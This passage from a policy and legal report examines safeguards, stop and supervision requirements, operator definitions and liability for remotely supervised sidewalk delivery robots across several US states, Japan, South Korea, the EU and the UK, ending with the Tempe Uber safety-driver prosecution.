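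| Case | Forbidden zone | Second confirmation | Speed cap | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coco robot, bus shelter | Probably prevents it | Helps if another person checks | Softer impact | Helps if the rule already exists |
| Serve robot, bus shelter | Probably prevents it | No effect if software was driving | Softer impact only if it also binds the software | No effect if software was driving |
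| Serve robot, police tape | Needs live police data | Probably prevents it | No effect | Probably prevents it |
| Serve robot, Waymo car | Could block entry on red | Helps before entry, harmful in the road | Could make it worse | May help |
| Serve robot, mobility scooter | No effect | No effect | No effect if software was driving | Helps only if someone was watching |
| Coco robot, railway | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | Quicker call to the railway |
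| Waymo car, school bus | Prevents it if closed at pick-up times | May help | No effect | May help |
| Tesla cars, remote driving | Little effect | Little effect | Already in force | May help |

Forbidden zones are the most effective safeguard against harmful instructions because they don't depend on anyone paying attention. Even an operator who can overrule false obstacle alarms shouldn't be able to send a robot through a bus shelter or onto a railway line. The zone has to stop robots from entering but let those already inside leave, or a robot that drifts onto the rails would be stuck there.

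Zones also have practical limits. A robot passing a shelter on a narrow sidewalk must know its position to well within a metre, but satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres between tall buildings. Maps also do not show police tape. After the Hollywood incident, Kashani suggested that police could send the robots current crime scene information, which would help if officers had time to send it. He also suggested software that recognises police and reminds the operator of the law. This would work even if nobody had updated the map.

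A second confirmation is useful only if it adds new information. An operator who has just decided to drive through a shelter will click "yes" again. A colleague might notice the walls, but would be looking at the same dim picture. At the police tape, the operator would have learned whether to cross by asking an officer through the robot's speaker.

Having a second operator check every decision would also delay the other robots. If each operator reviewed one colleague's decision for every decision of their own, and each review took as long as handling the original problem, their workload would double. In the queueing example above, with 20 robots per operator, the average wait would rise from 30 seconds to two minutes. It makes more sense to require a second opinion only for moves such as entering a road against a signal or passing a barrier, and never for a stop.

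Tesla's record is the best evidence on speed caps. The company told regulators that it allows remote driving only below 10 mph, according to the trade site Self Driving Cars 360. The three crashes that Electrek describes happened below that limit, so the cap didn't prevent them, though it probably kept the damage small. Waymo's tool for moving a stuck car out of a lane is limited to 2 mph and fixed steering angles. The company says it has never used the tool outside training.

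A delivery robot can be too slow to cross a road safely. Capping a remotely driven robot at 1 mph would be sensible beside a shelter, but at that speed the robot would take more than 22 seconds to cross a 10-metre road, compared with 4.5 seconds at 5 mph. The cap should therefore apply on the sidewalk and around obstacles, and lift once the robot has committed to a crossing.

Training costs little, and it would probably have helped the operator at the police tape, who needed a clear rule about strangers waving the robot on. But Serve began work on new procedures only after that incident, and Coco wrote its rule about shelters after an operator had driven a robot through one. Trainers tend to cover the last accident, so a new operator may learn never to enter a bus shelter and still steer a robot into the glass door of a bank.

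## What the law requires of stop and supervision functions

Most laws on delivery robots require some way of stopping the machine, and several require that a person be able to supervise it remotely. None of the laws compared here appears to limit how many robots one person may supervise or how long that person's commands may take to reach the robot. This leaves companies considerable room to write their own rules for remote operators, as Serve and Coco both did after an accident.

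### Arizona: a person who could be watching

Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* allows a business to run a delivery robot only if a human agent "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it. This rule is weaker than the active monitoring that some press accounts say Arizona requires. It sets no limit on the number of robots per person, and a remote operator who is busy with one robot is arguably still capable of monitoring another.

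Paragraph 7 of the Arizona Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements* goes further, requiring that the robot actually be monitored or controlled so that it doesn't unreasonably interfere with traffic or pedestrians. It doesn't specify that a human must do this or that it must be continuous. The paragraph also covers only interference, although the same section has a separate rule about yielding to others.

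A company whose robots send alerts could argue that its software monitors every trip. A pedestrian's lawyer could answer that nobody was monitoring or controlling a robot that blocked a curb ramp for 15 minutes before anyone noticed. The lawyer has the better argument, because software controls every delivery robot, so under the company's reading paragraph 7 would require almost nothing.

The capability rule may matter most when the connection fails, because no human agent is then capable of monitoring or controlling the robot. A company that lets its robots finish deliveries offline may therefore be breaking the law. The company could reply that its agent needs this capability in general, not at every second, and the rule's wording supports either reading.

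Arizona also requires brakes that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, but a robot can meet this requirement without giving anyone on the street a way to stop it.

### Pennsylvania: 30 feet away, then anywhere

Pennsylvania phases in remote supervision. In phase 1, an operator must stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of the robot and keep it in sight. In phase 2, nobody has to be on the street, but someone must monitor the robot remotely and control or override it if necessary, according to *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a guide from the state's transport department, PennDOT.

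Phase 1 normally lasts 90 to 180 days, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The department can waive this phase for a company that certifies a safe record in Pennsylvania or elsewhere. It can also send a company back to phase 1 on safety grounds, after giving notice and a chance for a hearing.

Under the statute, the department may approve phase 2 only if the company has operated safely in phase 1, but it can't keep a company in phase 1 for more than 180 days without the company's consent. PennDOT treats the move to phase 2 as automatic after 180 days. A company with a poor record could therefore reach phase 2 just by waiting, unless the department suspends its authorisation or attaches conditions to it.

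According to the department's list from October 24, 2025, Avride was still in phase 1 in State College 289 days after its authorisation. It had presumably agreed to stay in that phase, unless the list was out of date. In Philadelphia, it was already in phase 2 49 days after the listed date. This is less than the 90-day minimum, which suggests that the department had accepted its record from elsewhere.

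Phase 1 is a good test of the robot but a poor one of remote supervision. A person 9 metres away can see the street without a camera, hear a shout and walk to the robot in about seven seconds. Phase 2 depends on a video link and on how quickly someone answers alerts, and a company can complete phase 1 without showing that either is good enough. Robots are also allowed to travel at up to 12 mph in pedestrian areas. An operator on foot would have to run a five-minute mile to keep up, so unless the operator cycles, the robot will probably travel much more slowly in phase 1 than it is allowed to later.

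In a better trial, the remote operator would supervise the robot exactly as in phase 2, and the person on the street would step in only when necessary. The department could then ask how often that person had stepped in.

Pennsylvania also requires operators to hold a valid driver's licence from a US authority. The Arizona and Maryland provisions described here set no qualification for operators. The licence requirement restricts supervision from abroad. Coco's software moves remote operators between countries, but it could assign a robot in Pittsburgh only to someone with an American licence.

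A licence shows that someone knows the rules of the road, but not that they can judge distance on a flat screen, which remote drivers in Las Vegas reported as a problem. The statute bars the department from adding any licensing or authorisation requirements for operators, so the department can't create a remote operator's certificate. It might still be able to make training a condition of the company's authorisation.

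### Maryland: what the fire crew gets to read

Maryland requires delivery robots to have a system that can bring them to a controlled stop and limits their speed on sidewalks to 7 mph, according to Justia's *Operation of Personal Delivery Device* (2022). The same section does not require anyone to monitor the robots, but it does require the company to file an emergency response plan with instructions for first responders on how to deal with them.

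The Maryland Department of Transportation wants each plan to cover nine subjects, including how to disable the robot, how it responds to temporary signs at construction sites, and what it does when a person directs traffic by hand. The department has published four plans, two from Starship and two from Kiwibot, all for university campuses.

Starship's 2024 plan for Bowie State University reads like a customer FAQ. It assures first responders that the robot can't suddenly decide it wants "a trip to the beach". To answer how a robot yields to emergency vehicles, Starship repeats its description of the cameras and radar but doesn't explain what the robot does when an ambulance arrives. The plan gives responders no procedure for disabling the robot themselves and no phone number for the staff who can. It says that in a fire, Starship's team will use extinguishers and call the authorities if necessary,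 but this doesn't help the fire crew they call.

The plan includes useful facts, such as the robot's weight, dimensions and battery safety standards. It might also help responders to know that a robot waiting to cross may play a recording asking a passer-by to press the pedestrian button.

Kiwibot's 2022 plan for Stevenson University is better, mainly because it gives a phone number and a promised arrival time. In the crossing procedure it describes, the robot stopped before each street while a supervisor checked the cameras and waited for a group of people to cross with it. This is slow, but drivers are more likely to notice a group of pedestrians than a knee-high robot.

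Neither plan covers construction signs or hand signals, although a Serve robot went through police tape in Hollywood because human signals were misunderstood. The statute requires companies to file a plan and the state to pass it on to emergency services, but nobody has to approve the plan first. A firefighter needs about half a page that gives a phone number someone answers at once, where to press or lift, and the battery hazards.

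### Japan: a button, and a person who can really drive

Since April 2023, Japan has had a legal category for small remotely operated vehicles. According to METI's outline, they can be up to 120 cm long and 70 cm wide and must be unable to exceed 6 km/h (3.7 mph). Coco's newest model would be far too fast to qualify. Companies don't need a permit, but Osaka's police say they must notify the authorities at least a week before starting. Kagoshima's police say this is because the driver isn't beside the robot, so officers need to know in advance where the driver works and how to reach them.

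A November 2024 notice from the police in Shimane, a prefecture in western Japan, gives the most detailed explanation of the rules. To operate without a road-use permit, a robot must let a remote operator drive it forward and backward, turn it, change its speed and stop it, so a remote stop alone is not enough. Automatic collision avoidance may assist the operator, but a robot that follows its own program and can't accept remote driving doesn't qualify. A company that removed remote driving because its software no longer needed it would have to apply for road-use permits again.

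The stop button is compulsory partly so that a police officer can stop the robot by hand if the connection fails and it goes out of control. The button must be easy to recognise at night if the robot runs at night, and pressing it must stop the motor immediately. The listed criteria don't cover brakes, so a robot that meets them could still roll down a slope after the motor stops. They also don't specify who may restart the robot.

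Shimane's police check much more than the button. They ask companies for:

- the maximum number of robots one person can operate, and the number of remote operators and assistants
- what the robot does when the connection slows down or fails
- how the remote operator learns that someone has pressed the stop button
- what training operators receive
- how the company can later identify who was driving, if several people can control the same robot

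These questions are useful, and the answer to the last one would settle many arguments after a crash, but the notice sets no limit for any of the answers. The police use the robot's design documents to find out what will be on the street, not to decide whether the robot is safe. They can advise a company whose operators seem unable to do their duty.

A remote operator has a personal duty, similar to a car driver's, to work the controls properly and avoid endangering others. The notice gives examples of what an officer can order by phone or through the robot's audio equipment. The officer can order a drunk operator to hand over to a colleague, or an operator listening to music on earphones to make sure they can hear what they need to. If a robot has stopped partway across a road, the officer can order the operator to finish the crossing or turn back.

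Japan also prohibits remote operators from staring at a screen in a way that leaves them unable to slow or stop the robot at once. Screens used for remote operation are exempt, so looking at a second robot isn't a breach in itself. But an operator who waits for alerts from 20 robots can't immediately slow one they aren't watching, and the general duty to avoid endangering people still applies. Japan hasn't banned that way of working, but companies can't safely assume that the police will always accept it.

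### South Korea: tests before the street

South Korea has required safety certificates for robots on sidewalks since November 2023. Testers check 16 items, including speed, stability, security and control devices, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. Robots that weigh up to 500 kg and travel at up to 15 km/h are eligible. Baemin's robot, Dilly, was the sixth to pass.

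The legal basis is South Korea's Intelligent Robots Act, which has separate articles on granting and revoking certificates, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's index (2025). A ministry notice contains the detailed standards, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Notification of "Procedures and Standards for Outdoor Mobile Robot Operation Safety Certification"*.

A certificate can restrict a robot to what it has been tested for. Shin (2026), in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*, reports that Hyundai's MobED Pro, a 132.5 kg transport robot, received a certificate in June 2026 with two major limits. The robot can't use crosswalks, because Hyundai applied without taking the crosswalk tests, and it has to stay within the operator's sight, because its remote control works only over short-range wireless. Its speed is also limited to 5.86 km/h on slopes, compared with 10 km/h elsewhere.

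Korea's rule is more sensible than Pennsylvania's timetable. A Korean robot with an unsuitable remote link must stay in its operator's sight for as long as it has that link, while Pennsylvania lifts its line-of-sight rule after a set number of days. But a test of one robot can't show how well a company supervises a fleet. Baemin greatly increased the number of robots per remote operator after Dilly had passed its tests.

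### The European Union: no supervision, no movement

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It covers what manufacturers must do before a machine goes on the market or into service, so it mainly affects new robots. National traffic law still determines whether a robot may use the sidewalk.

The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, includes rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", a description that fits delivery robots. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function, defined as "remote non permanent surveillance" with the ability to give limited orders. A supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch all the time, but the system has to alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations, including ones that are about to happen. No robot can fully do this, as the fire scene in Jersey City showed.

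The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. Someone who steers a robot around a fence and on to the customer goes beyond that and is probably a "driver" under the regulation, and the rules for remote-controlled machines then apply. Such machines must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition makes the heartbeat and watchdog arrangement described earlier a legal duty, but the regulation does not set the length of the timeout.

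The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions when a supervisor gives it an order. In Europe, a remote supervisor therefore shouldn't be able to switch off obstacle detection just by pressing "go".

Two of the rules could cause trouble if engineers apply them literally:

- The machine must be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost connection counts as inactive, a robot halfway across a road might have to stop there.
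- The supervisor's orders may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and surroundings and its protective devices are working. "Stop" is one of those orders. Read literally, the rule would block a stop command because the video had frozen, which is exactly when a supervisor may need it most.

The drafters probably wrote the second rule with starting and moving in mind. Technical standards under the regulation should make clear that a stop command always works.

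European law doesn't clearly require a stop button on the outside of the robot either. The regulation's general section on stopping, which includes emergency-stop devices, doesn't apply to a machine's travelling function. Separate rules cover braking and stopping during travel, and they are written largely for a driver at the controls rather than a bystander on the sidewalk.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight, including the ability to interrupt a system with a stop button or something similar. That duty does not apply directly to delivery robots covered by the Machinery Regulation, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products listed there, and Article 14 is not one of them, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital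 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The duty may return through the machinery rules. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to add requirements for high-risk AI to those rules, and the requirements must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. EUROGIP notes that much will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, the supervisory function is the main EU rule on how people oversee these robots. It is more specific about movement than Article 14, so the change weakens the oversight rules for delivery robots less than it might seem.

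### The United Kingdom: robots without rules of their own

The UK has no stop or supervision rules written for delivery robots, and it isn't certain that they are allowed on the pavement (sidewalk) at all. They already run in Sheffield, Leeds, Bristol, Milton Keynes and several other British cities, according to *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter from the walking charity Living Streets to the transport secretary.

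The Highways Act 1835 bans driving carriages on footways. In a 2025 letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, the transport minister Peter Hendy wrote that the robots are probably "mechanically propelled" vehicles and may also be motor vehicles, in which case motor vehicle laws would apply even on the pavement. No court had tested the question.

Another transport minister, Lightwood, told Parliament in May that the government hasn't approved any of these services (*Delivery Services*, 2026). He promised a new category of low-speed zero-emission vehicles that would include pavement robots, but only "when parliamentary time allows". Eastern Eye's *England moves closer to legalising delivery robots for retailers* reports that a public consultation will come first.

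The current legal uncertainty suits nobody, except perhaps companies already operating. Either the robots are illegal motor vehicles that the authorities tolerate, or they are legal and each company can choose its own stop button, supervision and training. Starship hopes to run more than 10,000 robots in England, so Parliament would do well to settle these questions before the fleet reaches that size.

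### The empty columns

The table compares the rules described above. "None" means that they include no such requirement.

| Jurisdiction | Stop device | Remote override | Supervision ratio | Maximum delay | Operator training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Brakes for a controlled stop | A person capable of monitoring or control | None | None | None |
| Pennsylvania | Left to separate equipment standards | Required in phase 2 | None | None | US driver's licence, no robot training |
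| Maryland | System for a controlled stop | None | None | None | None |
| Japan | Button reachable from front and rear | Full remote driving | Company reports it, no limit | Company reports how the robot responds, no limit | Company reports it, no minimum |
| South Korea | Tests include control devices | Short-range control keeps a robot in sight | No known limit | No known limit | No known minimum |
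| EU, from January 2027 | Automatic stops, no clear duty to fit an outside button | Stop, start or move to safety | None | Timeout for remote driving, no figure | None in the machinery rules |
| UK | No robot-specific rule | No robot-specific rule | No robot-specific rule | No robot-specific rule | No robot-specific rule |

No jurisdiction in the table is known to cap the supervision ratio, set a numerical limit on delay or require a minimum amount of training in remote operation. Japan comes closest because it collects information on these points.

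It would be better to limit how long a robot may wait for help while it is in a road than to cap the ratio of robots to operators. A cap would be easy to write, but the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly a robot gets help, as the queueing example showed. A city or state could, for example, require companies to answer 95% of requests for help from robots in a road within ten seconds. A company could meet that target by hiring more remote operators or by keeping its robots at the curb until someone is free.

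A maximum delay should depend on speed. Suppose a legislator decides that a robot may travel no more than one metre because of delays in the video and controls, leaving aside the human's reaction time. The longest acceptable delay is then one metre divided by the robot's speed:

| Speed limit | Longest acceptable delay | Distance covered in 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h (Japan) | 0.60 s | 0.8 m |
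| 7 mph (Maryland sidewalks) | 0.32 s | 1.6 m |
| 12 mph (Pennsylvania pedestrian areas) | 0.19 s | 2.7 m |

The remotely driven test car in Luxembourg had a delay of about half a second. A robot with the same delay would stay within one metre at Japan's speed limit but not at either American one. One metre is arbitrary, but any fixed distance leads to the same pattern. A company with a slow connection could still comply by capping the robot's speed whenever a human is driving.

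Training rules could draw on the Las Vegas tests, where beginners made the most mistakes. A useful rule would require supervised practice before anyone drives a robot alone, and regular practice afterwards. In Pennsylvania, the legislature might have to change the law before the transport department could set such a requirement for individual operators.

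## Who the law treats as the robot's operator

Arizona, Texas, Nevada, Missouri, Washington, Pennsylvania and Maryland define a delivery robot's operator differently. Some name the company, some name the employee at the screen, and some accept either. In all seven, someone who only dispatches the robot isn't its operator under the statute. The definition affects who gets a traffic ticket and, in several states, who has to buy insurance or file an emergency plan. It doesn't settle who pays for an injury, because a person can carelessly cause harm without being the operator.

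### Arizona's rule, clause by clause

Section 28-1223 of Arizona's traffic code, published as Arizona Legislature's *Operator*, has four subsections. Subsection A requires a business to have a human agent who can monitor or control the robot. Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *Definitions*, an agent can be a director, an officer, an employee or any "other person" authorised to act for the business, so a contractor who supervises robots from a call centre probably counts.

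Under subsection B, the business is the operator of an engaged robot "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws". If a robot crosses a Phoenix street against a red hand signal, the business is responsible for the violation, whether the robot's software or a remote operator initiated the crossing.

The word "engaged" must cover remote driving as well as automated driving, because subsection C describes a robot that is engaged while an agent controls it. With self-driving cars, the word often means that the automated system is switched on. If it meant that here, the company would stop being the operator whenever someone took control remotely, and in most cases the robot would then have no legal operator.

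Under subsection C, an agent who controls the robot outside the scope of their job becomes its operator. A worker who remotely races two robots down an alley for fun would qualify, but one who misjudges a gap during a delivery wouldn't, because that is a mistake made while doing the job. Breaking a company rule doesn't normally take a worker outside the scope of the job either. For example, a Coco worker who drove a robot through a bus shelter during a delivery would still be trying to complete the delivery, even though the company has banned this.

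Subsection C leaves out the words that limit operator status to traffic law. Read literally, it makes the employee racing robots the operator for every legal purpose, while the company is the operator only for traffic law. It isn't clear whether the drafters intended this. An early Pennsylvania bill with similar wording included the limit in both provisions.

Under subsection D, nobody is the operator "solely because" they request a delivery or dispatch the robot. "Solely" here limits the reasons for treating someone as the operator, whereas in subsection B it limits the purposes for which the company has that status. Subsection D therefore doesn't exempt a company that dispatches a robot and also monitors it.

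### Operator status is not immunity

None of this wording gives anyone immunity from a negligence claim. To win such a claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. The defendant can be a restaurant, a platform or a mechanic as well as an operator.

An injured person can sue a company as the business that supervised the robot or chose its route. The company might correctly argue that it is the operator "solely" for traffic law and therefore not for an injury claim, but that argument doesn't help it much.

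The better defence argument is that the word "exclusively" in a different section replaces the ordinary law of negligence. That section, Arizona Revised Statutes' *Applicability of laws to personal delivery devices*, provides that the operation of a delivery robot is "governed exclusively" by the robot article and consistent local rules. Texas Transportation Code's *Devices Subject to Pedestrian Laws* (2019) has almost the same provision.

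This argument should fail. Both states require the company to carry liability insurance for damages arising from the robot's operation, which would be pointless if nobody could claim damages. Arizona's constitution also forbids the legislature to abolish the right to sue for injuries. The "exclusively" clause makes much more sense as a way to keep car rules, such as registration, from applying to small robots.

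Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Insurance and liability* (2020) makes state agencies and municipalities immune from certain suits by robot companies, but it doesn't extend that immunity to people who dispatch robots.

### How the clauses got there

Arizona's first robot law, *House Bill 2422* (2018), had no clause about operators or dispatchers. The traffic code's general definition of "operator" didn't cover delivery robots either, because it was written for people who drive or control motor vehicles, and the bill declared that a delivery robot isn't a motor vehicle.

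The current clauses date from a 2020 Arizona law. The Arizona State Senate's fact sheet on the bill repeats the dispatch clause but gives no reason for it. Texas had adopted nearly identical wording a year earlier, and the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) doesn't explain it either.

The Texas House committee's *Bill Analysis* describes the provisions on who counts as the operator as rules "for the purpose of assessing compliance with applicable traffic laws". This gives some support to reading the dispatch clause as a rule about traffic tickets rather than protection from lawsuits. The clause is probably meant to reassure customers and cafés that they won't be ticketed for a machine they can't steer.

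Pennsylvania's legislature first took the same approach, then abandoned it. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020) shows both the old and new text. The original version provided that nobody becomes "an agent of a personal delivery device" solely by dispatching it. That wording is nearly meaningless because agents work for companies, not robots. Lawmakers replaced it with a definition based on employees and dropped the word "solely".

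No court appears to have published a ruling on any of these clauses. A pending Arizona case might produce one. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, is suing Starship for negligence and strict product liability after a robot allegedly backed into her. But the court could resolve both claims without deciding who the robot's operator was.

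### Seven states, several operators

The table compares the definitions. Nevada's comes from *"Personal delivery device operator" defined* in the Nevada Revised Statutes, Missouri's from the text on Counsel Stack, Washington's from *Definitions* (2019) in the Revised Code of Washington, and Pennsylvania's from *Definitions* (2020) in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes. The Maryland Department of Transportation publishes Maryland's.

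| State | Statutory operator | Dispatcher who is not the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona and Texas | The company, for traffic law; a worker who controls the robot outside the job | Someone with no other link to the robot ("solely because") |
| Nevada | A person or company that exercises control or monitoring | One that "solely" arranges for or dispatches the service |
| Missouri | A company or its agent that exercises control or monitoring | One that "merely arranges for and dispatches" it |
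| Washington | An employee or agent who is able to control or monitor the robot | One who "only arranges for and dispatches" it |
| Pennsylvania | An employee whom the company permits to control or monitor the robot | Any individual who dispatches it |
| Maryland | A company or its agent with "active or passive" control or monitoring | Anyone who arranges for and dispatches it to serve another person |

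The choice between "solely", "merely" and "only" probably makes no difference in practice, because each word limits the exclusion to people whose involvement ends with the dispatch. The Pennsylvania and Maryland laws have no such word, which causes problems.

Pennsylvania's definition of a "PDD operator" excludes an individual who dispatches the robot. Yet the state's general prohibition allows only a PDD operator or the holder of a state authorisation to operate one. Read literally, these rules would make it illegal for an employee of a small fleet to send out robots in the morning and then supervise them.

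Maryland's wording, read literally, has the stranger result that no operating company would be an operator, because they all arrange for and dispatch robots to serve other people. Nobody would then have to file the emergency response plan that the state requires of operators. A court would almost certainly refuse to read either law this way, but adding "solely" would rule out that reading.

States also differ on how closely someone must be involved to count as the operator. In Washington, an employee only has to be someone who *can* control or monitor the robot, so everyone on shift with a working login might be its operator at once, including someone who has never looked at it. Nevada and Missouri require the person or company to *exercise* control or monitoring. It is debatable whether a remote operator does this while waiting for alerts from 20 robots. Maryland's phrase "active or passive"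 probably covers this kind of waiting, which makes its definition the best of these for a modern fleet.

Nevada also doesn't treat people who only store, charge or maintain robots as operators. This exclusion covers a field worker who plugs robots in overnight, but it wouldn't cover one who drives them by hand to their waiting spots, as the field workers in Seoul did, because steering a robot is a form of control.

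When either the company or a worker can be the operator, it is unclear who must fulfil the operator's other duties. Missouri requires the "operator" to maintain at least $100,000 in liability insurance for the robots under its control. The legislature surely meant the company, but the definition also fits an hourly employee. Washington avoids this problem by calling the business an "eligible entity" and using "operator" only for the human. Pennsylvania takes much the same approach, calling the business an "authorized entity".

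Pennsylvania requires a PDD operator to be an employee, which raises a different problem for companies that use contractors. If a court read "employee" strictly, a remote worker supplied by an outside firm could not legally drive a robot in Pittsburgh, even with an American driving licence. Arizona's broad definition of an agent doesn't create this problem.

### A customer, a restaurant, a platform and an AI agent

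Customers are the easiest case because all seven states exclude people who request a delivery from the definition of operator. Customers wouldn't meet the definitions even without that exclusion, since choosing a building entrance in an app isn't control over navigation. Even a customer who picks an address across a railway line in the hope of filming a crash isn't the operator, though a prosecutor might well be able to charge them with another offense.

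Suppose a restaurant owner sees brown water running down the street, loads a robot and presses the button to send it. The robot stalls in an intersection, and a cyclist swerves into a parked car. The owner has requested and dispatched a robot, so the exclusions apply. Watching the robot on a map afterwards probably isn't "monitoring" either, since the owner can't act on what the map shows.

The owner could, however, be the operator in Nevada if the remote operator pauses the robot at the water's edge and the owner takes over with a handheld controller, because the owner is then exercising control. Missouri's definition requires the operator to be the operating company's agent, so the owner would qualify there only if the company had made the owner responsible for navigating the robot.

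The owner could face a negligence claim whether or not the law treats them as the operator, because they knew about the water and the remote operator may not have. The operating company may also be at fault, because it could have checked the weather or refused the trip.

A platform such as Uber Eats mostly arranges deliveries. If its software assigns a delivery to a Serve robot, and Serve then plans and supervises the trip, Serve is the operating company and the platform is at most a dispatcher. This is true whether or not a person pressed a button, because a company that dispatches through software is still dispatching.

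The platform comes closer to being an operator if it decides which streets the robots may use or watches them through their cameras. DoorDash has gone further by building its own robot, Dot. If DoorDash also supervises Dot on the road, it can't deny being the operator by pointing to the dispatch of the delivery, for the same reason that Serve can't.

A company that both dispatches and monitors its robots is the operator in Arizona, Texas, Nevada and Missouri. In Washington and Pennsylvania, the definition of operator fits the company's employee instead, but the law still gives the company duties under a separate term. Only in Maryland could the company argue that nobody is the operator, and only by reading the definition literally.

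An order from an AI agent changes little about who counts as the operator. Software that books a robot for a shop through Serve's developer portal isn't a person, a company or an employee, so it doesn't fit any of the definitions. The natural reading is that the shop requested the delivery, just as it would have by phone. Serve still dispatches and supervises the robot.

In these statutes, an "agent" is a person authorised to act for a business, not an AI system. A company therefore couldn't meet Arizona's requirement for a human agent by having an AI agent watch the cameras. If a future portal let a shop's AI agent choose the route, the shop might be exercising control over navigation, which could make it an operator in Nevada. Serve's present portal doesn't allow this.

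### What a remote operator can be fined for

In Arizona and Texas, the law treats the company as the robot's operator, so a worker who remotely sends a robot across the street on a red light shouldn't get the traffic ticket. The worker risks a ticket only when acting outside the scope of the job.

Washington reaches a similar result. The human is the operator there, but the notice of an infraction is mailed to the company's registered agent within 14 days (*Revised Code of Washington 46.75.050*). *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1325* requires companies to register an agent located in the state to handle these notices. The authorities process the infraction like a parking ticket, and it stays off the agent's driving record.

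Fining the company is sensible because a police officer who sees a robot run a red light can read the name on its side but can't tell who, if anyone, was driving it. The fine also reaches whoever can change the software, the route or the training.

Pennsylvania leaves its remote operators in a worse position. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Criminal penalties* sets a fine of $25 to $1,000 for a company that breaks the robot rules, but a "person" who violates the general prohibition must pay at least $500. That prohibition covers operating a robot without permission and operating it in violation of any part of the robot law, including its speed limits and its duty to yield.

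A remote operator who lets a robot exceed 12 mph in a pedestrian area could therefore face a minimum fine 20 times the company's. These are summary offences, the lowest grade of crime in the state, but $500 is a lot for someone on an hourly wage.

A good argument against this reading is that the company's $25 minimum would hardly ever apply if every breach of the robot rules also violated the general prohibition. The $500 clause's heading, "Unauthorized operation", also suggests that lawmakers meant the clause for people running robots without permission. A court should probably limit it to them. The legislature softened the penalty from an earlier version of the bill, which made the same offence a misdemeanour.

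### When a mistake could become a crime

Under the Code of Virginia, "any entity or person" who uses a delivery robot to engage in criminal activity is criminally liable for that activity. This would cover a dealer who sends drugs in the food compartment, whether or not the dealer counts as the robot's operator, and it gives dispatchers no special protection.

The clause adds little to ordinary criminal law, since delivering drugs is already a crime with or without a robot. It also doesn't make carelessness a crime. A remote operator who looks away and hits a pedestrian commits an offence only if another law makes that conduct criminal.

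Texas's general criminal code matters more to remote operators. Under the Texas Penal Code section *Criminal Responsibility of Person for Conduct in Behalf of Corporation*, people who act for a company are as responsible as if they had acted for themselves, so "I was doing my job" is no defence. If failing to carry out a company's legal duty is a crime, the person with primary responsibility for that duty can also be guilty. This is more likely to apply to a manager who leaves a whole shift without supervisors than to a worker who misses one alert.

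Convicting the company of a serious crime is harder. The Texas Penal Code section *Criminal Responsibility of Corporation, Association, Limited Liability Company, or Other Business Entity* allows a felony conviction only if a majority of the governing body or a high managerial agent authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

If a remote operator recklessly drives a robot into a cyclist and the cyclist dies, a prosecutor can build a case against the operator from the control log and the video. To convict the company, the prosecutor has to trace the offence to someone senior in it. So even if the law treats the company as the operator for a red-light ticket, the employee who was driving may be the only realistic defendant after a death.

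### The safety driver in Tempe

There is no known prosecution of a delivery robot's remote operator. The nearest example involves a self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on a dark street in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*.

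Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if its automated functions failed. Federal investigators found that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023). Prosecutors said she was streaming a television show on her phone. She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

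Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. More than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). She pleaded to an "undesignated" felony, which a court could later reclassify as a misdemeanour, according to LAist.

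Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, although the National Transportation Safety Board found serious failings in Uber's system. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. The board also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers.

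The Vasquez case shows that a prosecutor may charge the person whose job was to watch, even though the software was driving. It isn't binding precedent. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether her conduct was negligent homicide, and no appeal court ruled on how much attention the law requires.

A remote operator's position also differs from hers in several ways:

- Vasquez had one car to watch, while a remote operator may be responsible for 20 robots.
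- She could see through the windscreen and brake directly, whereas a remote operator depends on a video picture and a network link.
- Uber assigned her to watch the road continuously. Baemin's remote operators wait for the system to give them a task, so looking away from a robot can be part of the job.
- A car at 40 mph has several thousand times the kinetic energy of a 35 kg robot at 5 mph. A robot can still kill someone, for example by knocking an elderly person into the road, but a death is much less likely.

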